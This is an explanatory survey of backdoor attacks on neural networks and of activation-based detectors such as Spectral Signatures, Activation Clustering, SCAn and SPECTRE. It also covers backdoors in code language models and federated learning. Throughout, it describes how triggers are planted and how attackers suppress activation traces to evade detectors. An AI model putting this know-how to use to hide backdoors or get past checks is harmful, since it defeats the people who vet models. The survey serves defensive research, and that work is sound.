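# Backdoors hidden in a neural network's activations: attacks, detection and limits

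## What it means for a backdoor to be hidden in a network's activations

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually wants the model to assign every picture with the trigger to a single class, called the target class. Researchers report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class, and the clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on pictures without a trigger. The attacker needs both to be high, since nobody would deploy a model that does badly on ordinary pictures.

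Most later work starts from the form of the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used in *BadNets*. They copied some pictures from a training set of handwritten digits, added a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, labeled the copies as a different digit, and trained an ordinary network on the enlarged set. That corner is always dark in the original pictures, so no clean digit could trigger the backdoor by accident. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's label to only 0.09% of the triggered digits, and its error on clean digits rose by 0.17 percentage points, so a buyer who tested it on clean digits would have found nothing wrong.

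Gu and colleagues then trained a network on American street signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger and labelling stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. They tested three different stickers, and with each one the network misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained without the backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

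A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered to plant the backdoor. The poisoned samples in *BadNets* had wrong labels, which a person looking through the data might notice. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes these "dirty-label" attacks from "clean-label" ones, in which the attacker changes only the image and every poisoned sample keeps a plausible label.

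### From picture to activation vector

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols,

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} is the incoming list, w_i and b_i are weights and constants that training has fixed, and φ is the non-linear function. The outgoing list a_i is the layer's activation vector, or latent representation, with one number for each neuron in the layer. The last layer before the output of the digit network had 512 neurons, so the network turned every digit into a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

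*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) splits a classifier into two parts, F = l ∘ f. The feature extractor f computes the last activation vector from the input. The final linear layer l computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those activations, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

Two pictures can therefore produce very different activations but get the same answer. Suppose f produced just two numbers, one large when the picture shows whiskers and one large when it shows the trigger, and that the score for "cat" were their sum. A cat might give (5, 0) and a lorry with the trigger (0, 5). Both score 5 for "cat", but anyone who looks at the two numbers can tell the pictures apart. Ordinary training does not bring the two sets of activations together, because it compares only the final answer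 with the label.

Real networks behave much like the toy one. Gu and colleagues studied a street-sign network with a backdoor. In its last convolutional layer, which applies small filters across the picture, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other neurons. Qi and colleagues confirm that, across many attacks, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class tend to form separate groups in activation space. This tendency is called latent separability, and an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in the activations has to suppress it.

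### Who attacks and who defends

How much an attacker can shape the activations depends on what the attacker controls. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, divides attackers into those who can only manipulate the training data and those who also control the training process. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds attackers who edit a model's weights directly.

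A poison-only attacker alters some of the training data. This might be someone who posts doctored pictures online for others to collect, or a firm that gathers or labels data for the victim. The victim then trains a network from scratch on this data. Because the network does not exist when the attacker poisons the data, the attacker cannot know what activations it will compute.

An attacker who controls training hands the model over once it is trained. Gu and colleagues considered a user who rents training from a cloud provider or downloads a finished network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point to public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model for others to download. This attacker can measure the activations during training and choose a training objective that penalises any difference between activations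 on triggered and clean inputs. Someone who edits the weights of a finished network can inspect it in a similar way, and may need no training data.

The original attack, BadNets, is hard to place in this scheme. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to change the data, the training settings and even individual weights, but they planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning data, and later comparisons count BadNets as a poison-only attack. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) classify it this way in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which studies ten attacks. Five only poison data, four control training and one modifies a trained model. They do not rank the attacks by strength, because an attacker with more access can be expected to leave less of one kind of trace.

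Defenders also differ in what they have access to. Someone filtering a dataset has all the poisoned samples, mixed with clean ones, but does not know which are which. This defender can train a network on the whole set, collect the activations for each class and look for a group that differs from the rest. If the attacker did the training, the victim may never receive the poisoned data, and without it cannot use this kind of defence.

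Someone inspecting a delivered model has the weights and usually a few clean pictures, but no example of the trigger. The backdoor's trace in the activations appears only when a triggered input goes through the network, so the inspector often has to reconstruct a candidate trigger first. A defender who screens inputs while the model is in use has the advantage of receiving real triggered inputs, though perhaps rarely, but must judge each input as it arrives.

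All three are forms of detection. Xu and colleagues distinguish detection from mitigation, which removes the backdoor's effect by pruning neurons or by further training. Mitigation does not require finding a backdoor first.

### Pixels, frequencies and the semantic domain

"Stealthy" can mean several things in this literature. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three domains. The spatial domain is the arrangement of pixels, and a trigger is stealthy there if the altered picture looks like the original. The spectral domain describes the same picture by its frequencies, meaning how much of it consists of gradual changes in brightness and how much of fine, rapid ones. A pattern too faint to see can still produce an unusual amount of some frequency. The semantic domain, also called feature space or latent space, is the space of features that a model computes from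 the picture. A trigger is stealthy there if the activations of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones.

Making a trigger harder to see in a picture does not necessarily make the backdoor harder to detect in the network's activations. Tajalli and colleagues compared BadNets with BppAttack, which hides its trigger by slightly coarsening the colour values, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They measured visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean a smaller change to the picture. BppAttack reached 40.5 and BadNets 25.8, which means that BppAttack's mean squared change was about thirty times smaller. They then measured how clearly the poisoned samples stood apart in activation space with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are more clearly separated. With 5% of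 the training data poisoned, BppAttack scored 0.500 and BadNets 0.507. Retraining with new random seeds typically changes such scores by about 3%, so the two attacks were equally detectable by this measure.

An invisible trigger can even leave poisoned and clean inputs more clearly separated in the activations than a visible one does. Qi and colleagues tested ISSBA, whose invisible trigger differs from picture to picture, and Blend, which visibly mixes a second image into the whole picture. ISSBA had a silhouette score of 0.39 and Blend had 0.26, where a higher score means clearer separation.

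Xu and colleagues suspect that this happens because a trigger that changes few pixels, or changes them only slightly, has to rely on more influential features inside the network to force the same answer. This conjecture has weak support as a general rule. If it held broadly, attacks that change the picture less would show larger separation in the activations. Over 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about −0.1 between the size of the change and the separation. A trigger's visibility to the human eye is therefore a poor predictor of its visibility in the activations.

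The word "semantic" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. A semantic trigger is a meaningful object or property used in place of an artificial pattern. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, lists these as one of three early families of triggers, alongside patches and "functional" triggers such as a slight warping of the picture. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) gives the examples of green cars, cars with racing stripes, and two particular objects appearing together. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), the triggers are everyday objects that a person wears or holds.

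Such triggers give the attacker a practical advantage because, as *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out, a rare car colour or a certain combination of words can occur in an input the attacker has never touched.

Whether a trigger is semantic depends on the input, while stealth in the semantic domain depends on the activations, so a backdoor can have either property without the other. A network trained to misclassify green cars might well use a separate group of neurons for them, which would leave a trace in the activations. A meaningless patch can leave little trace if whoever trains the network penalises that trace during training.

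### Degrees of hiding

A backdoor has perfect semantic-domain stealth when two distributions of activation vectors, P and Q, are the same. P is the distribution of f(x) when x is an ordinary picture of the target class. Q is the distribution of f(T(x)) when x is a picture from another class, T adds the trigger, and the model classifies the result as the target class. Both sets of pictures receive the same label, so the comparison stays within one class. To be hidden, a lorry that the model calls a cat must have the activations of a cat.

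A test D takes an activation vector and answers 1 for "triggered" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

| Pr[D(h) = 1 for h from Q] − Pr[D(h) = 1 for h from P] |.

A test that flags 90% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. If P equals Q, every test has an advantage of 0. Small differences between P and Q still matter, because a defender who filters a dataset can pool thousands of vectors and may detect a difference that is too small to identify any single triggered sample.

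Some poison-only attacks use a fainter trigger in the training data than in the inputs that later activate the backdoor. The poisoned samples that a dataset filter examines then differ from the triggered inputs that the deployed network receives, and a backdoor might be better hidden in one set than in the other.

Published claims of stealth vary in strength, but they fall well short of claiming that no test can find the backdoor. The weakest claim is that a backdoor evades one named detector, which may mean little. When Qi and colleagues planted 150 samples poisoned by the Blend attack in CIFAR-10, the detector Activation Clustering removed none of them, while SPECTRE removed 96.4%, even though both look for an unusual group in the activations of a class. Tajalli and colleagues therefore reject evasion as a definition of stealth, because a defence can miss a trace that is present.

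A more demanding standard uses a tester who knows which samples are poisoned. The tester finds the linear boundary, a flat surface, that best separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones, and checks how well it works. Real defenders don't know which samples are poisoned, so if this boundary fails, no defender who relies on a linear boundary can succeed. Qi and colleagues applied this test to two of their own attacks, which were designed to suppress separation through poisoned data alone. The poisoned and clean samples lay much closer together than in earlier attacks, but the boundary still showed a difference.

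A backdoor that passed this test could still be detected by another. For example, if activations are single numbers, with clean samples at 0, 1 and 2 and poisoned ones at −9 and 11, no single cut separates the clean points from the poisoned ones, but the rule "more than 5 away from 1" picks out exactly the poisoned points. The informed boundary can also make a hidden backdoor look detectable. In a space with more dimensions than there are samples, a flat surface can usually divide any two groups, so the boundary has to be tested on samples that weren't used to draw it.

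The most demanding standard is that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, where "efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of its input. Tests that could succeed but would take impossibly long don't count. Experiments cannot show that a backdoor meets this standard, because nobody can try every algorithm. That requires a proof, which normally assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. Choudhary and colleagues observe that earlier attacks on practical networks offered only heuristics or resistance to particular defences, and they give such a proof for tests that examine a model's weights. A proof about activations is different, because a defender who has a triggered input has evidence that the weights alone do not provide.

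### Measuring the separation

Between these standards researchers need a number for how far two groups lie apart, and the usual choice is the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points of its own group and b its average distance to the points of the other group. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the whole set is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that a point sits close to its own group and far from the other. A value near 0 puts it on the border, and a negative value means that it lies closer to the other group than to its own.

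Suppose clean samples lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and poisoned samples lie at 8 and 9. The clean point at 1 has a mean distance of a = 1 to the other two clean points and b = 7.5 to the poisoned points, so its silhouette score is s = (7.5 − 1) / 7.5 = 0.87. The average score over all five points is 0.84. If the poisoned samples lie at 1 and 2 instead, a is still 1 for the same clean point, but b falls to 0.5, so s = (0.5 − 1) / 1 = −0.5. The average over all five points drops to −0.3.

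The score can be low even when the poisoned samples are far from the clean ones, if they are also far from each other. The poisoned points at −9 and 11 lie further from the clean samples than 8 and 9 did, but each scores −0.5, and the average over the set is only 0.32. Something similar happens in real networks. Tajalli and colleagues found that the poisoned samples of WaNet, an attack that warps the picture slightly, split into subgroups according to their original class, which lowers the silhouette score. They therefore propose an additional measure that compares each subgroup with the clean target class separately.

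Scores from different papers are not comparable either. Qi and colleagues computed theirs directly on the activations, whereas Tajalli and colleagues first applied t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data onto two dimensions and distorts distances. Both calculations also required knowing which samples were poisoned, so the scores are useful for evaluating an attack afterwards. A detector doesn't have this information and can apply the formula only to estimated groups.

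The adjusted Rand index scores guesses about how samples are grouped. It counts how often two groupings of the same samples agree on whether a pair belongs together, then corrects for chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and a score near 0 means they agree about as often as expected by chance.

A silhouette score can also be low because the network never learned the backdoor. On a convolutional network, BppAttack had a success rate of 99.8% and a silhouette score of 0.500. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated the attack on a small vision transformer, the silhouette score fell to 0.174, but the success rate fell to 3.5%, so the lower score doesn't show that the backdoor was better hidden.

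## How activation-based detectors separate poisoned from clean samples, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published four detectors that filter a training set by the activations of its samples. All four rely on latent separability, a detectable difference between the activations of poisoned and clean samples, which ordinary attacks produce.

### Why poisoned samples form a group of their own

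Qi and colleagues discuss two explanations for this separation and regard them as heuristic and compatible. One comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). A lorry with a trigger still looks like a lorry, and its wheels and outline add to its score for "lorry". To classify it as a cat, the network has to give the trigger a signal strong enough to outweigh these features. Only poisoned samples carry this signal, which distinguishes them from real cats.

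The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. It can label every poisoned sample "cat" by detecting the trigger, without using any of the features by which it recognises cats. The network has then learned two nearly unrelated tasks that share a label, so poisoned and clean samples produce different activations.

In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), Tang, Wang and colleagues showed that the rest of a picture can matter little once the trigger is present. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset using images from only one class, amounting to 0.5% of the training data. The network then classified 99.6% of triggered images from that class as the target class. It did the same with 54.6% of triggered images from all classes, although the trigger had appeared on only one class in training. When they pasted the trigger onto random images with no traffic sign, the network classified 98.7%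 of them as the target class. Both explanations fit this result. They also suggest that, to avoid detection, an attacker would have to weaken the trigger's signal or tie it to the picture's real features, which later attacks try to do.

### Spectral Signatures

The detector of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction in activation space along which a class varies most, on the theory that a group of poisoned samples will have stretched the class in that direction. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data as it stands. For each class, the defender collects the activation vectors h₁, …, hₙ from a late layer and subtracts their mean h̄. Stacked as rows, the centred vectors form a matrix. Its top right singular vector v is the direction of greatest variation, and its first singular value measures how much the samples vary along v. Each sample then gets the outlier score

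τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²,

which is its squared distance from the class mean along v. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class. The method removes 1.5 times that many samples from every class, because it does not determine which class the attacker targeted. With a limit of 500, each clean class of 5,000 pictures loses 750.

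Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned samples to one class, with a single coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In the eight attacks in their main results, the success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake, and clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The method left at most 7 poisoned samples in the data when 500 had been added, and up to 57 when 250 had been added. Even with 57 left, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time after retraining.

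The singular values measure this stretching. In one experiment, the attacker added a grey pixel to images of planes and labelled them "bird", and the first singular value of the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613. In another, the attacker added a brown pixel to images of cars and labelled them "cat", and the first singular value of the cat class rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second singular value of the poisoned bird class was 1,207, close to the clean class's first value of 1,194, and the poisoned cat class had the same pattern. The poison seems to have added one new direction with the largest singular value and moved the old directions down one rank.

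The method fails on raw pixels because pictures of birds differ so much from one another that a changed pixel does not stand out. It failed even when Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger around during training. The detector therefore needs the network to amplify the trigger first. Simpler measurements on the activations were not enough either, since the lengths of the vectors differed somewhat between clean and poisoned samples but overlapped heavily.

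Tran and colleagues' method removed poisoned samples even from a varied class, which might be expected to hide them. When they merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and added poisoned cars to it, the method removed every poisoned sample in all eight runs. When they labelled poisoned pets as cars instead, at most 6 remained.

### What the lemma guarantees

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. Let the clean and poisoned samples of a class have mean activations μ_D and μ_W. Let ε be the poisoned share, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The lemma guarantees separation if

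‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

With σ = 1, the two means must be about 7.7 apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 14.1 apart when 3% is. Poisoning fewer samples therefore weakens the guarantee, unless the poisoned samples are also further from the clean ones.

Clean and poisoned samples count as separated if there is a cut-off distance from the overall mean, measured along v, such that fewer than a share ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie within it. The two groups can still overlap considerably. In a class of 900 clean and 100 poisoned samples with ε = 0.1, just over 90 poisoned samples and just under 90 clean ones could lie beyond the cut-off.

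The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, which describes its variance in every direction. Writing Δ for μ_D − μ_W,

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the variation within each group, and together they contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the means. Along the line joining the means, it contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², which at the lemma's threshold equals 6(1 − ε)σ², or 5.4σ² when ε is 0.1. Directions far from that line have less variance, so v must lean towards it, and some algebra shows that the gap measured along v keeps at least two thirds of its squared length. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, so few samples from either group can cross a gap this wide.

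The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality has to hold even for the worst-case distribution, and Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary. Their measurements suggest that the condition is much stricter than the method needs. The poisoned planes moved the mean activation of the bird class by 6.2. If they made up 500 of 5,500 samples, the clean and poisoned means were about 68 apart. A first singular value of 1,194 over 5,000 clean birds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 in the widest direction, for which the lemma requires a distance of about 137. The actual distance was about half that, yet at this level of poisoning the method removed nearly all the poisoned samples.

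If the clean and poisoned means coincide, Δ is zero and the last term of the covariance vanishes. The lemma then gives no guarantee, however much the two groups differ in other ways. Detection may still be possible: in the earlier example, the clean samples at 0, 1 and 2 have the same mean as the poisoned ones at −9 and 11, but the squared score still picks out the poisoned pair. No theorem of this kind covers such cases, however, and an attacker who can move the poisoned samples' mean onto the clean one removes the only signal the proof relies on.

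### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that clean and poisoned samples get the same label for different reasons. They too train a network on the suspect data and sort the activations of the last hidden layer by class. Distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions, so they first reduce each activation vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique for finding statistically independent sources of variation. Then they split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres, assigns every sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

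K-means always returns two groups, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one of the groups and then has it classify the samples left out. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones go to the class they came from. The score is the number that keep their label divided by the number that go to the most common other class.
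- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split fairly evenly. If 15% of a class is poisoned, the split is usually close to 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** The defender computes it for the two groups that k-means found. A high score suggests that the class really consists of two groups.

Of the three methods, reclassification worked best, but it takes the most computation because it requires further training. Across ten classes from three datasets, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5, so the suggested cut-off of 1 separated them by a wide margin. The other two methods, which use group sizes and silhouette scores, can fail. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71 to 29, almost exactly like one clean class of digits, and its silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poison.

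In these tests, with 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the activations put 99.97% of samples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also made no mistakes on stop signs that had a sticker and were labelled "speed limit", or on positive film reviews that ended in a nonsense word and were labelled "negative". Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s made little difference to its accuracy.

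Chen and colleagues offer a further reason for the separation. A poisoned 4 still looks like a 4, and the network had to learn to tell 4s from 7s to classify clean digits. In their plots, the poisoned samples lay near clean samples of their original class. This is slightly at odds with Tang and colleagues' finding that the trigger alone nearly decides the outcome, though the original class and the trigger could both push a sample away from the target class.

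These tests used a lot of poison, at least 10% of the class. K-means minimises the total squared distance between samples and their cluster centres, and a small group adds little to that total. When poison is scarce, splitting the clean samples in two can reduce the total more than separating them from the poison.

### SCAn: one group or two

SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) tests whether a class is better described by two groups than by one, instead of always splitting the class in two. Tang and colleagues first described it in 2019 and formally published it in 2021. They designed it after finding that Activation Clustering fails to detect a backdoor whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class.

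They model the activation vector of a sample in class t as

r = μ_t + e,

where μ_t is the identity of the class and e is variation within it. In face recognition, μ_t would describe a person and e the pose, lighting and expression. The central assumption is that e follows the same distribution in every class: people smile in much the same way. This lets the defender learn the covariance S of the variation from all classes together, using a small set of clean data, and then apply it to a class that may be contaminated. Earlier detectors looked at each class in isolation, where the poison can distort the very statistics that ought to expose it.

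For each class, SCAn fits one group with mean μ_t and then two groups with means μ₁ and μ₂, all with covariance S. It finds the two groups by starting from a random division and repeatedly updating the means and the assignments. The test statistic compares how well the two descriptions fit:

J_t = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)],

where the sum runs over the samples of the class and μ_j is the mean of the group to which SCAn has assigned the sample. Multiplying by S⁻¹ measures each distance in units of the normal variation in that direction.

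For samples on a line with S = 1, a clean class at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 has squared distances from its mean that add up to 4. The best split into two groups lowers this sum to 0.7, so J, the reduction, is 3.3. A class with clean samples at 0, 1 and 2 and poisoned ones at 8 and 9 has a sum of 70 as one group and 2.5 as two, so J is 67.5. Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so J for a single class means little on its own. SCAn compares each class's J with the median across all classes and flags classes far outside the usual spread.

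Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored networks on traffic signs for each of two kinds of attack, and set every detector to catch 95% of the targeted classes. Against ordinary triggers, neither Activation Clustering nor SCAn wrongly flagged any clean classes. Against triggers that work only on images from one class, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn 0.15%. Tang and colleagues invented both SCAn and the second attack, but Qi and colleagues later also found that SCAn outperformed Activation Clustering on that attack.

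SCAn needs a little clean data. In one test 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and the detector still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean pictures were contaminated. An attacker can weaken SCAn by targeting many classes at once, because it looks for a class that differs from the others. With 1% of the data available as a clean reference, it began to miss targeted classes when there were eight or more triggers. When SCAn screens inputs one at a time, it needs about 50 triggered inputs before its statistics become reliable. Its assumption of shared variation also fits faces and road signs better than a dataset that mixes frogs with aeroplanes, although SCAn did well on CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests.

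### SPECTRE: rescaling by the clean covariance

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, trace the failures of Spectral Signatures to its use of the direction in which a class's activations vary most, which need not be the direction that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Clean activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and poisoned samples often stand apart in a direction where clean samples hardly vary. In one test with 125 poisoned samples, the attack success rate rose from 63% with no defence to 83% after filtering with Spectral Signatures, because the method had removed clean pictures and kept the poisoned ones.

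Suppose the clean samples in a class have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, and 5% of the class is poisoned and sits 5 units higher. By the covariance formula above, the poison raises the vertical variance from 1 to about 2.2. The greatest variation is still horizontal, so scores along that direction don't separate poisoned from clean samples. A defender who knew the clean variances could rescale each direction so that the clean samples had a variance of 1, which is called whitening. The horizontal variance would then be 1 and the vertical variance about 2.2, so the greatest variation would be vertical, the direction in which the poisoned samples are shifted.

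The defender does not know the clean covariance, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, an algorithm that recovers the mean and covariance of the majority even if a minority of the samples are corrupt. The estimator is proven accurate when the clean data is Gaussian. Dividing by the covariance of the whole class, including the poison, would set both variances to 1 and erase the difference between them.

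That proof requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The activations in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions and a class had only 5,000 samples, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto k directions of large variation. The projection can lose the direction that separates the poison if k is too small, and the robust estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large. For each of a range of k values, the algorithm removes the suspected samples, rescales all samples by the covariance of those that remain, and measures how abnormal the full set looks. It then keeps the k with the highest score. The same measure is used to identify the target class, and it did so correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

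After rescaling, SPECTRE gives each sample h the score

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the rescaled samples, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The formula gives more weight to directions in which the variance exceeds the value of 1 expected of clean data. With α = 0 all directions count equally, and with α infinite only the top one does. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which in the two-dimensional example makes the vertical direction count about 55 times as much as the horizontal one. In one test with a strong attack, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 poisoned samples in the data and α = 4 left none. In a test with a weak attack, equal weights left 22 and α = 4 left 5.

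Tests on CIFAR-10 compared three defences over 15 versions of two attacks, which used coloured pixels or a faint wave pattern as triggers. After SPECTRE, the attack success rate was never above 0.4%. After Spectral Signatures, it fell below 1% in only one of the 15. In three versions of clean-label attacks with 125 poisoned samples, Spectral Signatures removed 1, 0 and 28 of them, while SPECTRE removed all 125 each time. In a test with three pixel triggers and 125 poisoned samples, SPECTRE removed 123, but only 37 when it used the ordinary covariance instead of the robust estimate, and none when it skipped the rescaling.

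Tran and colleagues had obtained much better results with Spectral Signatures on the same dataset and a similar network, so the method's success presumably depends a good deal on the trigger and the classes. All the defences in this comparison were also given the expected number of poisoned samples.

### The four detectors on the same attacks

Qi and colleagues tested all four detectors against six attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned samples. When all of these samples carried the target class's label, they made up about 3% of that class. Among the six attacks, Dynamic uses a different trigger for each image, CL is a clean-label attack, and TaCT is Tang and colleagues' attack, whose trigger works only on images from one class. The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

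| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| CL | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |

Spectral Signatures did worse as the poisoned and clean groups moved closer together, roughly in line with the silhouette score. Activation Clustering and SCAn were less consistent. Averages near one third and two thirds over three runs suggest that they often found either nearly all of the poison or none of it. SPECTRE found almost all of it and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the clean samples, compared with more than 4% for Spectral Signatures. SPECTRE did better on these older attacks than on attacks designed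 to suppress the separation, some of which poison only the data while others control training. Researchers have since built detectors that use several layers instead of one.

The share of poisoned samples removed does not reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned samples for both ISSBA and TaCT, but after retraining, the attack success rate was 1.1% for ISSBA and 96.4% for TaCT. Some backdoors evidently need far fewer poisoned samples than others, so a backdoor may still work after a detector has removed most of them.

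### Three defences that look for other clues

Papers on new attacks usually test them against three more defences, none of which looks for a separate group in the training data.

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches a trained network for the smallest pattern that makes it assign any picture to a given class, and repeats this for every class. Making a network classify every picture as a cat normally takes a large pattern, but a small one is enough if a backdoor targets that class. A class whose pattern is abnormally small compared with the others is probably the target, and the pattern approximates the trigger. The search assumes a small trigger that works on every picture. When Tang and colleagues tested it against triggers that work only on pictures from one class, it flagged the target class in only 89 of 1,376 backdoored networks.

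*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) screens inputs while the network is in use by blending each incoming picture with others and checking how much the predictions vary. For an ordinary picture, the prediction changes from blend to blend. If a trigger dominates the network's decision, the prediction stays the same, so the predictions have low entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. STRIP needs only the network's outputs. It fails when the trigger depends on other features of the picture, because blending destroys them. On traffic signs, with STRIP set to catch 95% of triggered inputs in both cases, Tang and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 1.8% against ordinary triggers and 75.4% against triggers tied to one class.

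*Fine-Pruning* (2018) mitigates backdoors by targeting neurons like those Gu and colleagues had found, which activate only when the trigger appears. The defender runs trusted clean data through the network, removes the least active neurons until accuracy begins to fall, and then briefly trains the network further on clean data. In most tests, this eliminated backdoors that aim at a single target class. Against an attack meant to cause any misclassification of traffic signs, it lowered the success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had anticipated the pruning. Chen and colleagues object that the method reduces accuracy somewhat and needs trusted data, which may be hard to obtain.

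### Spectral scores in code models and federated learning

Spectral Signatures remains in use, partly because it is simple and needs no clean data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied it on language models that write short descriptions of computer programs. The attacker's trigger was a harmless change to the program, such as an added line of code that never runs, and it made the model describe the program with a fixed false sentence. Researchers working on code backdoors had been scoring samples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one. Le and colleagues tried 28 configurations on nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate, and in six of them found a configuration that worked better than the usual choice.

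The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 10.8% for configurations with ten or more directions and 97.8% for those with three or fewer. This fits the diagnosis of Hayase and colleagues, since a small amount of poison is unlikely to dominate the top direction. With 5% or 10% poisoned, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error and the average attack success rate stayed above 75% either way. Le and colleagues chose the best configurations after measuring the outcome, so a defender could not expect to do as well. Their results, like those of Qi and colleagues, suggest that the share of poison a filter removes is a poor measure of how well it works. Across all configurations, that share had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the success of the defence, compared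 with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data that they keep private, so no central defender can inspect the training set. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) has the participants inspect their own data instead. Each participant's software flags a sample if it has an unusually high spectral score or falls in the smaller k-means group in its class. The software then trains a small generative model on the flagged samples and sends only that model to the server. The server combines these models, generates artificial suspicious pictures, and trains the shared classifier to give no definite answer to them.

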